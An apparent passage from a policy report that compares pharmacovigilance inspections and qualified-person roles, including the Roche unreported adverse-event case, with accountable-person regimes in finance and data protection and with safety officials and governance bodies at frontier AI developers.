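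Many of these companies knew that something was wrong before inspectors arrived. One company, inspected in 2017–18, already knew about several of the widespread failures that inspectors found. Another, inspected in 2018–19, had identified some of its deficiencies before the inspection or while preparing for it, and inspectors could not confirm that its most important safety work complied with the rules.

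The results of repeat visits are also discouraging. In 2021–22, five inspections followed earlier critical findings, and two of them led to another critical finding. The first involved the superseded leaflets. In the second, inspectors had previously found that a company had failed to submit periodic safety reports for two active substances, and they now found the same failure for four.

Quality systems are supposed to prevent this, but corrective action is one of their weakest parts. In 2019–20, nine of the 11 major findings on audits and deviations concerned corrective and preventive action. For example, companies had let plans run well past their deadlines or had not dealt with the root cause.

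Inspectors also made nine major findings about master files in the same year, six of them because the annexes were incomplete or wrong. The most common errors were in the lists of contracts and products, which inspectors use to plan their visits. In one 2017–18 case, the file left out parts of the company's system, which disrupted the planning and conduct of the inspection.

### Roche and the 80,000 reports

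The best-documented case began with a routine inspection. MHRA inspectors visited the UK headquarters of Roche, a Swiss drug company, in January 2012 and returned at the end of February, according to *Roche v SOS for Health* (2014), a High Court judgment in a later dispute over the case. The inspectors' draft report contained three critical findings.

The inspectors were particularly concerned about Access Solutions, a US programme that Roche's American subsidiary, Genentech, ran to help patients and doctors arrange insurance and funding for its medicines. Genentech used outside firms, including McKesson, for some of the work. The MHRA found that Genentech and McKesson had received reports of adverse events and had not passed them on. Many of the medicines corresponded to products that Roche sold in Europe, so EU law required Roche to assess the reports even though the patients were American.

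According to the European Medicines Agency (2012), there were about 80,000 of these reports, and nobody had evaluated them to see whether they described suspected adverse reactions. *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*, a *BMJ* news article (Wise, 2012), adds that the reports were missing from Roche's global safety database.

The reports included 15,161 deaths, but the programme recorded every participant's death, whatever the cause, to manage insurance and shipments. The agency did not know how many of the deaths were caused by a medicine rather than the patient's disease. Some of the reports might also have reached European authorities by another route, such as the patient's doctor. Roche later gave a lower total, which regulators still had to verify.

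According to the agency, Roche itself identified the 80,000 reports at the time of the inspection. The inspectors' questions, or Roche's preparation for them, probably prompted the search. Regulators would have struggled to find the problem from EudraVigilance alone. The inspection also exposed problems with about 23,000 suspected reactions from Roche's other reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

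#### More records and a safety review

European regulators told Roche to assess every report and submit a revised action plan by 27 June 2012. In the summer of 2013, Roche wrote to EMA that Genentech had found about 1.2 million additional records from Access Solutions. These were source documents that might contain safety information, not confirmed reactions. Roche had been repairing its system for about a year without knowing how much material it had to review.

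The MHRA inspected Roche again in the UK in October and November 2013, and Genentech in the United States that November, to check how Roche was reviewing the records.

PRAC meanwhile examined the new safety data for 19 medicines with EU-wide licences and others with national licences. The European Medicines Agency announced in November 2013 that the review had found no important new safety concerns and that patients should continue taking the medicines as before. Roche kept submitting data, and in 2016 the agency reached the same conclusion about the later material, as it explained in *Infringement procedure against Roche*.

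As far as regulators could tell, the unread reports contained no evidence of a major danger, but nobody could have known that before someone assessed them. The review also could not fully make up for the delay, because staff investigating the cause of a death several years later would probably get less information from the patient's doctor than in the first month.

#### Five years without a fine

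In June 2012 the European Commission asked EMA to open an infringement procedure against Roche, and EMA did so on 23 October. This was the first case under the Penalties Regulation, according to a note on the outcome by the law firm VBB, *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017).

EMA had no inspectors or enforcement officers of its own, so the MHRA lent it a member of staff. EMA finished its investigation report in April 2014. The European Commission sent the case back in July 2015 to have certain facts examined further, and EMA delivered an updated report a year later. On 15 December 2017, the Commission announced in *Pharma investigations* (2017) that it had closed the case "without penalty".

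The Commission was satisfied with what Roche had done to correct the problems. In a statement in the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, Roche said it had accepted all the inspection findings and improved its systems.

Roche challenged the 2013 re-inspection in court, arguing that the MHRA had used the visit to collect evidence for a case that could end in a large fine, without telling the company. Roche said that if it had known, it could have taken legal advice and considered its right to silence. The Court of Appeal held that the inspection was lawful, according to *Medicines Regulator’s Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal*, an account by the barristers' chambers Monckton.

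Even so, the dispute shows the difficulty of using what companies tell inspectors to penalize them. Inspectors learn a lot because companies answer questions openly and treat the visit as a chance to fix problems. If those answers can also support a fine, a company has a reason to send lawyers to the interviews and volunteer less. But the threat of a fine is not very credible if regulators never use the answers for enforcement.

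The Roche case is strong evidence that an inspection can uncover a large failure and make a company fix it. It is much weaker evidence that fines deter such failures, because Roche paid no fine after more than five years of proceedings.

The MHRA made four critical findings on patient support and similar programmes in 2013–14, at least two of them for problems that companies had failed to fix since an earlier inspection. It made none the following year. Publicity about Roche may have persuaded other companies to check their own programmes, but the numbers are too small to be sure. In 2016–17, inspectors found another company that had no global procedure for collecting reports of adverse reactions from such programmes, even though it already knew about the deficiencies.

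### Why the totals are hard to interpret

If the MHRA's rate of critical findings halved next year, it might be because companies had become safer, or because inspectors had visited different companies or written up their findings differently.

Risk-based selection strongly affects how many critical findings inspectors report. In 2021–22, the 14 inspections that followed a tip-off, other intelligence or an earlier critical finding produced four critical findings, while the 18 routine inspections produced two. A year with more routine inspections will tend to look better even if no company has changed. For the same reason, the table does not show how many companies across the industry have critical failures.

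The number of findings also depends on how inspectors group breaches. The MHRA often combines several into one finding. For the company without a permanently available QPPV, it put the missing records, the unsupervised contractor, the lack of audits and the poor training records into a single critical finding. Another inspector could reasonably have divided these into three findings.

Inspectors grade a finding partly on the company's history. The missing safety reports for two active substances were graded as a major finding on the first visit and as critical on the second, when the failure was repeated. A rise in critical findings can therefore mean that companies are fixing faults more slowly rather than creating more of them.

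In 2020–21, the MHRA replaced its broad inspections with four narrower types, each focused on particular activities. It carried out 37 inspections, up from 22 the year before, and the average number of findings fell from just under six to 3.8. Four inspections, all limited to one technical area, had no findings. The pandemic also forced inspectors to work remotely that year. The difference between the figures before and after this change is very weak evidence of whether companies improved.

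The average number of findings about quality systems rose by 66% in 2013–14, after the 2012 rules strengthened the requirements for audits, training and procedures. The MHRA attributed the increase to the new legislation. A company that worked just as it had before could have received more findings because it had more requirements to meet.

Some of the findings themselves might not survive a serious challenge. In the Roche litigation, the company's QPPV, Peter De Veene, testified that companies tend to accept inspectors' findings without question, even when the findings do not strictly follow the law or guidance. They hope that cooperation will soften the final report. He was testifying for a company that was suing the MHRA, but the incentive he described is plausible.

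The most important gap in this evidence is that every company in the table was inspected, so there is no way to tell from it what would have happened without inspections. Improvement between two visits doesn't prove that the first inspection helped, because companies revisited after an unusually bad result will often do better the next time anyway. Part of that result may have had a temporary cause, such as a difficult database move or the departure of several experienced staff.

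Authorities could test this more directly by using the random element that EMA already allows in choosing companies to inspect. They could take several hundred companies with similar products and records, inspect a random half, and leave the others until later unless an urgent concern arose. After a few years, they could compare how many serious cases each group had reported late, how many reports it had lost, and how long it took to add a warning to the pack after the first cases of a new reaction. To count lost reports fairly, they would have to check the original records in both groups, so even the comparison group would undergo a small inspection.

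## Whether naming a responsible person changes what firms do

A randomised trial would be even harder to arrange for qualified persons than for inspections. Every company with a licence in the EU must have a qualified person, so researchers have no comparison group there. Most of the useful evidence comes from other industries, where legislators have created similar roles and researchers have sometimes compared firms with and without them.

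### How a name could make a difference

The argument for naming a responsible person is that someone whose job and reputation depend on the monitoring system would pay closer attention to it. They would ask for information, and colleagues would know whom to send it to. If they found a problem, they would raise it with the people who could fix it, and go to the regulator if those people refused. The regulator would also benefit from having one person to call.

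Marta's week followed this pattern, but any of these steps can fail. Suppose a named person looks hard enough for a given problem 80% of the time, finds it in 80% of those cases, and persuades managers to act in 80% of the cases they find. The whole sequence then works only about half the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$$

Each step would need different evidence. To show that a personal stake matters, researchers would need to find that, after a law raised the stakes for named individuals, failures fell more at the firms it covered than at similar firms it didn't. Information is easier to study, since company records should show how many days after a failure the named person heard about it. To study escalation, researchers would need to know what managers did with the person's warnings, how often the person went to the regulator, and whether they still had the job a year later.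 Regulators could measure the value of a single contact by timing the answers to urgent questions.

### Research on QPPVs

Very little of this evidence exists for medicines. There appears to be no published survey that asks a representative group of QPPVs how much authority they have, whom they report to and how many clients they serve, and no study that links such answers to companies' safety records. An Italian national survey, *The evolution of the Pharmacovigilance department in the pharmaceutical industry* (2024), is about whole departments.

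*Landscape analysis of pharmacovigilance and related practices among 34 vaccine manufacturers’*, a survey of companies in emerging countries, offers limited evidence that some firms have procedures they don't use. Of the manufacturers, 73% said they had procedures for internal audits of their safety monitoring, but only 59% said they carried out such audits, a difference of about five companies. These figures are self-reported.

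The MHRA's cases of absent and bypassed QPPVs show that a legal duty to appoint someone does not guarantee the later steps.

Israel has a stricter version of the role. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, the health ministry must approve each company's QPPV, who must be a pharmacist or physician with an Israeli licence and at least two years' experience. This became law in 2013 through an amendment that also made reporting compulsory for companies, hospitals and health insurers. It would therefore be hard to separate the effect of the named person from that of the new reporting duty by comparing companies' reporting before and after the amendment.

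### Similar roles in other industries

Three other roles are similar enough to compare. In British finance, the most senior managers of a bank or insurer each answer to regulators for a defined part of the business. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer to advise on the law and monitor compliance. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires manufacturers to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance".

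The medical device role is the closest to the QPPV. *Person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC)*, from the standards body BSI, explains that regulators wanted an identified individual to ensure that devices comply when the manufacturer releases them and that the manufacturer monitors them afterwards. The role's required qualifications are more specific than the QPPV's. According to Medical Device HQ's *Article 15*, the person needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years' such experience without the degree. There appears to be no published survey of people in this role, so the device rules offer another design to consider but no evidence of its effects.

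| | QPPV | UK senior manager | Data protection officer | Device compliance person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a regulator approve the person? | No in the EU, yes in Israel | Yes, before appointment, though planned reforms would relax this for some posts | No, but the organisation gives the regulator their contact details | No |
| Protection from dismissal | None specific to the role | None specific to the role | The employer may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job | The employer may not disadvantage them for doing the job properly |
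| Personal penalty | None in EU pharmacovigilance law | Fines and bans | None in the GDPR | Depends on national law |
| Power to stop an activity | No | Often, as part of their executive job | No, they advise and monitor | No express veto, but they must ensure checks before release |
| Duty to report outside the firm | Must answer regulators and, under EMA's guidance, volunteer relevant safety information | Must disclose what regulators would reasonably expect to know | Must cooperate with the regulator, with no general duty to report the employer | Must ensure that the firm reports serious incidents |

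None of the four roles combines approval by a regulator with special protection from dismissal. The British role puts the most pressure on the individual, and the data protection role gives the most independence. The British model should do better if naming someone works mainly by giving them a personal stake, and the data protection model should do better if naming works mainly by letting them speak freely.

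### Senior managers in British finance

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. A parliamentary commission had concluded that senior bankers escaped responsibility for failures around the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions, and that responsibility not assigned to an individual is held by no one.

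Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. If something goes wrong, regulators can ask whether the manager responsible took reasonable steps to prevent it. Below this level, the firm itself must certify each year that staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed 140 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Of those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

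The PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its policy worked, and it advised caution about the results for this reason. This matters much more than the size of the sample. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions under the regime, but with 117 senior managers answering, the margin of error on the 94% is only about four percentage points if the sample was representative.

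The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, surveyed ordinary employees, which makes its evidence somewhat more persuasive. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey had no comparison group outside the regime, and the range of employees it covered widened over time.

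The PRA's other figures are ambiguous. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, it received 16 notices about senior managers, when it supervised about 7,850 senior management posts. Either very few senior managers misbehaved or firms were reluctant to report them, and the PRA thought the number looked low. Firms also cut the bonuses of responsible individuals after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the new regime had added to these cuts.

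Approval is equally hard to evaluate. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications to appoint senior managers, and firms withdrew 98 of them. The PRA had never formally rejected one. Some of the withdrawals were probably rejections in practice, because a firm that expects a refusal has reason to withdraw first. Firms may also avoid proposing weak candidates because they expect scrutiny, although application counts would not show this.

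#### Few people pay a penalty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, can also investigate senior managers. Figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) through a freedom-of-information request show that the FCA opened 12 such cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one between January and October 2024. Since 2022, it had closed 28 cases without action and taken action in two.

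The FCA then opened seven more investigations between November 2024 and July 2025, including three into chief executives, according to *A View From The Exchange* (2025) by Ashurst, another law firm. Ashurst also reports that the investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed in that period had lasted 62 months on average. A manager might reasonably fear five years under investigation even if a fine was unlikely. So the regime may deter managers despite the low number of penalties, but the favourable surveys don't prove that fear of a penalty changed behaviour.

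The British evidence reasonably supports the claim that making named people responsible helps a regulator find the right person and get an answer. It also suggests that executives know they might have to account for their decisions. None of it measures whether the regime made banks safer.

### Chief risk officers and bank risk

American banking offers a better test of cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees the bank's risks. Banks with at least $10 billion needed a risk committee on the board. Some large banks already had both, and others had to add them.

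*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to appoint a risk officer with the change at large banks that already had one. If daily swings in share price fell by one percentage point in both groups, for example, the new officers would explain none of the fall.

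Bank risk fell after the law passed, but the researchers found no sign that risk officers or committees had caused the drop. In this comparison, they found weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it that had not chosen to comply, reasoning that a bank with $51 billion in assets is much like one with $49 billion. They found no effect in either direction in that comparison.

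The study measured risk by the volatility of a bank's shares and by its average loss on the worst 5% of trading days. It counted a bank as having a risk officer if an executive's title included the word "risk". Public documents did not show whether the officer was competent or reported directly to the chief executive, as the law required. The study is therefore a good test of whether creating the post is enough, but it provides little evidence about what a risk officer with real authority can do.

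Research on authority is more encouraging. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored American banks on the strength of their risk management, using characteristics of the risk officer and the board committee. Banks with stronger risk management had less exposure to very large losses, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues' summary of the later published version. This may be because well-run banks choose both strong risk officers and safer investments. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this statistically, but a law that affects only some banks allows a cleaner comparison.

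Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a study of the 2007–08 crisis, which found that bank shares performed better where the risk officer reported to the board. Together, the studies suggest that reporting lines and resources matter more than having someone with the title.

This applies only to a limited extent to medicines or AI. Banks make money by taking risks, and a risk officer who thought a bank too cautious might properly tell it to take more. A QPPV has no equivalent reason to want more adverse reactions. QPPVs also produce complete and punctual case reports that regulators can use, and a study of share prices does not show whether naming someone improves reporting.

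### Data protection officers

The GDPR gives data protection officers several protections that QPPVs lack. Employers may not tell these officers how to do their tasks or dismiss them for doing those tasks, and the officers must report directly to the highest level of management. In 2023, 25 European privacy regulators investigated whether employers followed these rules in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the regulators together, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

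They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers, and 17,490 (28%) replied. One regulator handled 10,257 of the replies, so the board mostly reported averages and medians of the national results to keep one country from dominating.

In the median country, only 46% of data protection officers worked full time in the role, and 34% served more than one organisation. Several regulators worried that outside officers had taken on too many clients, which may also happen with outsourced QPPVs. Nearly all organisations (97% in the median country) asked their officer for advice on the law. An officer who only answers questions will miss problems that nobody asks about, but far fewer organisations (70%, and 31% in one country) had their officer monitor their assessments of high-risk uses of personal data.

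Escalation was also weak. Officers most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said that the officer was not expected to report to top management at all, although the law requires it. Some organisational charts showed only a dotted line between the officer and senior management. One regulator warned that officers who did not control their own budgets might hesitate to criticise an employer who could cut their funding.

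The survey also exposed a conflict between the officer's power and independence. In the median country, 17% of respondents said the officer took part in decisions about how to use personal data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an officer may have a conflict of interest if another post lets them decide why and how the organisation uses the data. Such an officer would be checking their own decisions. A safety official at an AI developer who approved each release and then ran the monitoring would face the same problem, because every serious failure after release would cast doubt on their approval.

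These results may well be too favourable, because organisations filled in most of the questionnaires themselves. The board also noted that answers about compliance were generally more positive in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys. People may tell investigators what the law requires, but different kinds of organisation also took part in each, which may explain some of the difference.

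The board did not compare privacy breaches at organisations with strong and weak officers, so its survey gives no estimate of how much good the role does. The survey is still strong evidence that employers can appoint someone with legal independence and then give them too little time, information or access to use that independence.

### Does the named person become a scapegoat?

A company could respond to a failure by blaming the named person and changing little else. The first penalty under Britain's new conduct rules for senior managers shows why this is a concern. In 2018, the bank TSB disrupted its customers' services when it moved them to a new computer system. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, according to the law firm Linklaters. A bank-wide migration involves many people's decisions, but regulators do not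 appear to have fined any other TSB executive.

Regulators fined the bank £48.5 million, nearly 600 times as much as they fined Abarca. He was a senior executive with defined responsibility for technology, not a junior employee whom the bank picked out afterwards. In another case, the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes this as only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaching the conduct rules since 2016. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, but they don't support the idea that regulators routinely punish a subordinate and spare the firm.

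Scapegoating by employers is harder to detect. In the European data protection survey, between zero and 4.35% of respondents in each country said an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalized for doing the job. Employers gave most of these answers, and officers who had already lost their jobs were unlikely to receive the questionnaire, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

The best protection is probably to define the person's responsibilities before anything goes wrong, judge them on whether they took reasonable steps, and keep the company liable as well. The British rules do all three. The QPPV rules also keep the company liable, but they make the QPPV responsible for work that other people control. Adding a large personal fine would be unfair unless the law also gave the QPPV more authority.

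Personal liability may also put good candidates off. Most firms told the PRA in 2020 that the regime had not stopped them from recruiting the people they needed, though some reported difficulty recruiting technology specialists from outside finance. In a 2025 government consultation, several firms said the regime deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This could be a serious problem for frontier developers, most of which need to recruit in the United States.

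### Do other managers stop worrying about safety?

Appointing a specialist might make everyone else less careful. A product manager who used to worry about safety problems may decide that they are now the safety department's job.

The strongest evidence that naming a responsible person changes what firms do comes from banks before the 2008 crisis. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks bought more new, complex derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They examined the 157 largest banks between 1995 and 2010, according to the University of Toronto. They suggest that trading-desk managers policed their own behaviour less once the bank had an expert to do it, an effect they call "organizational licensing".

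Their second explanation is that the risk officers themselves favoured derivatives because they wanted the most profit from each unit of risk. If so, the bank should have changed the officers' goals, whereas if traders had become less careful, it should have kept them personally responsible for their trades. Banks that planned to expand into derivatives may also have hired risk officers for that reason, in which case the appointment would not have caused the expansion.

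The later study of Dodd-Frank found only weak evidence of any increase in risk, too little to conclude that appointing a specialist usually makes a firm less safe. But the evidence is enough to make it unwise to give a specialist all the responsibility. British regulators avoid this by naming the executives who run each part of the business. The head of technology answers for technology and the finance chief for finance, while the board keeps its collective duty. The QPPV is more like a risk officer, since other executives make most of the decisions about the medicine. A law for AI developers could name both a safety official and the executive who decides on releases, so that the executive could not treat safety as someone else's job.

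### Do firms produce records in place of safety?

This criticism has the most support. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the British government concluded from ten years' experience that several of the regime's statutory requirements created administrative work without further improving conduct or governance. Large firms complained that annual certification meant thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become "a formality".

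The government plans to remove the certification requirement from legislation and let regulators write a simpler replacement. It also wants to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying regulators instead of waiting for approval. The government and regulators aim to halve the burden of the regime. The legislative changes still need Parliament's approval.

Most of the 58 responses to the consultation came from financial firms and their trade associations, which benefit from lighter rules. A few respondents warned that removing certification could weaken standards, especially at small firms. Still, the government is keeping the central idea that named executives answer for particular parts of a firm. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) also defends this idea, saying the regime is widely regarded as having made financial firms safer.

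Some of the paperwork has been useful to regulators. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the responsibility map and statements of responsibility in the TSB case will have helped the PRA, which seems to have had no difficulty establishing that Abarca was the manager responsible. Such records are valuable because the firm has to state who is responsible before it knows what will go wrong. An annual certificate that someone is still fit for their job commits the firm to very little, as does the boilerplate statement in a master file that the QPPV has sufficient authority.

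The Treasury also plans to repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibility, because firms complained about having to update the statements for minor or temporary changes. Regulators would then decide in their own rulebooks how much detail to require. If they let the statements go out of date, they would lose one of the few parts of the paperwork that have demonstrably helped them identify who was responsible for a failure.

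## Safety officials at AI developers

Frontier developers, like British banks, put responsibilities in writing, but mostly in safety policies that they adopted voluntarily and can change themselves. Some of these policies name a single official, and others rely on committees.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The closest counterpart to a QPPV is the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, makes the officer responsible for carrying it out. The post dates from the policy's first version in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

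The officer reviews major contracts, checks that the safety work has enough resources and deals with reports that the company has broken its policy. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether the report's risk assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead.

This is more power over the product than Marta has. But the policy's governance rules don't explain what happens if the two disagree. They also set no qualifications for the officer, provide no deputy, and give no special protection from dismissal.

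Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, usually learn of these decisions afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already pose. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a report, according to the policy's record of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

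The policy does not require the officer to tell a regulator anything. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, and it "may" tell the public. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures.

In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, held the post, according to AI Productivity, a technology website. A senior scientist can probably get information and attention that a junior compliance officer could not. But someone who helps direct the research also has a stake in the models they may have to hold back.

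### OpenAI's advisers and directors

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, splits the work between staff and directors. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards for the most capable models. The group can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can reject this advice, so the group is in much the same position as the QPPV when a leaflet may need a new warning.

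In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy behind its Preparedness Framework (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). According to *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post relaying a *Financial Times* report, the company had dissolved the Preparedness team by August 2026 and moved its work to other groups, five months after recruiting the team's leader from Anthropic.

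The work may continue elsewhere in the company. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and dissolving a team does not revoke it. But a drug company that reorganised its safety department would still have to keep a QPPV and tell regulators who that person was, whereas OpenAI has no equivalent obligation to keep a head of preparedness.

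The Safety and Security Committee has more independence. It oversees safety practices across OpenAI and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on an earlier version of the committee but left in 2024. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI at a US government standards agency, has since joined.

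Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, this committee can halt the release of a model. Formally, this power is stronger than any a QPPV has. But the committee's members are directors who do not run the monitoring, so they depend on staff to tell them when there is a reason to use the power.

In early October 2026, OpenAI shelved the launch of a version of its Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether the committee, the advisers or the executives made that decision.

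### Google DeepMind's councils

Google relies on groups. Google (2026), in an update on its AI governance, explains that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company Alphabet, complements the launch reviews. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

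Google DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg was leading in April 2025. The council recommends safety measures and works with a separate Responsibility and Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

In April, Google added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its protocols for severe risks. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the section thin and criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. In a 2025 version, Google aimed to share information with governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but this was not a duty and no individual was responsible for it.

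The table compares the main bodies.

| | Anthropic's officer | OpenAI's advisory group | OpenAI's board committee | DeepMind's launch forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | One designated employee | Internal safety leaders | Directors of the Foundation | Internal reviewers |
| Reports to | Shares decisions with the board and Trust | OpenAI's leadership | The Foundation's board | Google's management |
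| Power over a release | Joint approval with the chief executive | Recommendation only | Can halt it | Approves it |
| Personal duty to alert a regulator | None in the policy | None in the framework | None known | None known |

A regulator that wanted an urgent answer about Claude would at least know which job title to ask for, whereas at Google it would have to work out which of several councils was responsible.

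### What the law asks of people

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined.

Under the code, each signatory commits to allocating four responsibilities. In the code's model arrangement, a board committee or another independent body oversees the management of systemic risk. The executives who run research and products manage the risks from their own work. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works. A company that adopts this arrangement is presumed to meet the commitment, but it can choose another.

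The monitoring executive in this arrangement may not also run research or product development. A chief science officer could therefore manage the risks of new models but would be a poor choice to monitor how well the company manages them. Anthropic could satisfy the code by giving the monitoring job to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer.

This is better designed than the QPPV role in one respect, because it leaves the executives who create the risk responsible for managing it, as the British finance rules do. But the code gives none of these people a personal duty to contact the regulator.

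The AI Act does place such a duty on the authorised representative that a developer based outside the EU must appoint before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. Developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

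If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations under the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. QPPVs have no duty to resign and explain why. But the representative can be a company, such as a law firm or the developer's own European subsidiary, and it does not run the developer's monitoring, so it may know much less than a QPPV about what has gone wrong.

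California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. Each developer decides whether those practices include a safety officer.

SB 53 is more specific about whistleblowers, protecting employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors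 every quarter.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law close to California's, which requires governance practices rather than designated personnel. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027. It appears to have no whistleblower section, so employees would rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

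The EU has extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. Employees in several places may therefore go to an authority, but they are not required to. By contrast, EMA expects Marta, as part of her job, to pass on information that bears on a medicine's safety.

### Two public resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years in total there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies should not be making these decisions alone.

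The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much more capable than people. He was giving his own view and did not announce any change at the company.

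David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in an essay for *The Atlantic*, published on 3 October, that OpenAI's method of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes this passage from a TechCrunch report. Robinson repeated to NPR that the culture was broken, according to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

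Constantin quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's reply, reported by Bloomberg. The company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These may all be real improvements, but outsiders can't tell from the reply whether staff now have enough time to check a model before launch.

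The resignations are fairly weak evidence for a QPPV-like role. Neither man was responsible for the whole monitoring system, and neither describes managers suppressing a particular finding in the published accounts. Their main complaint was that the companies were moving too fast, which a better reporting line would not necessarily change. People who raised a concern internally and got it fixed are also much less likely to appear in the news.

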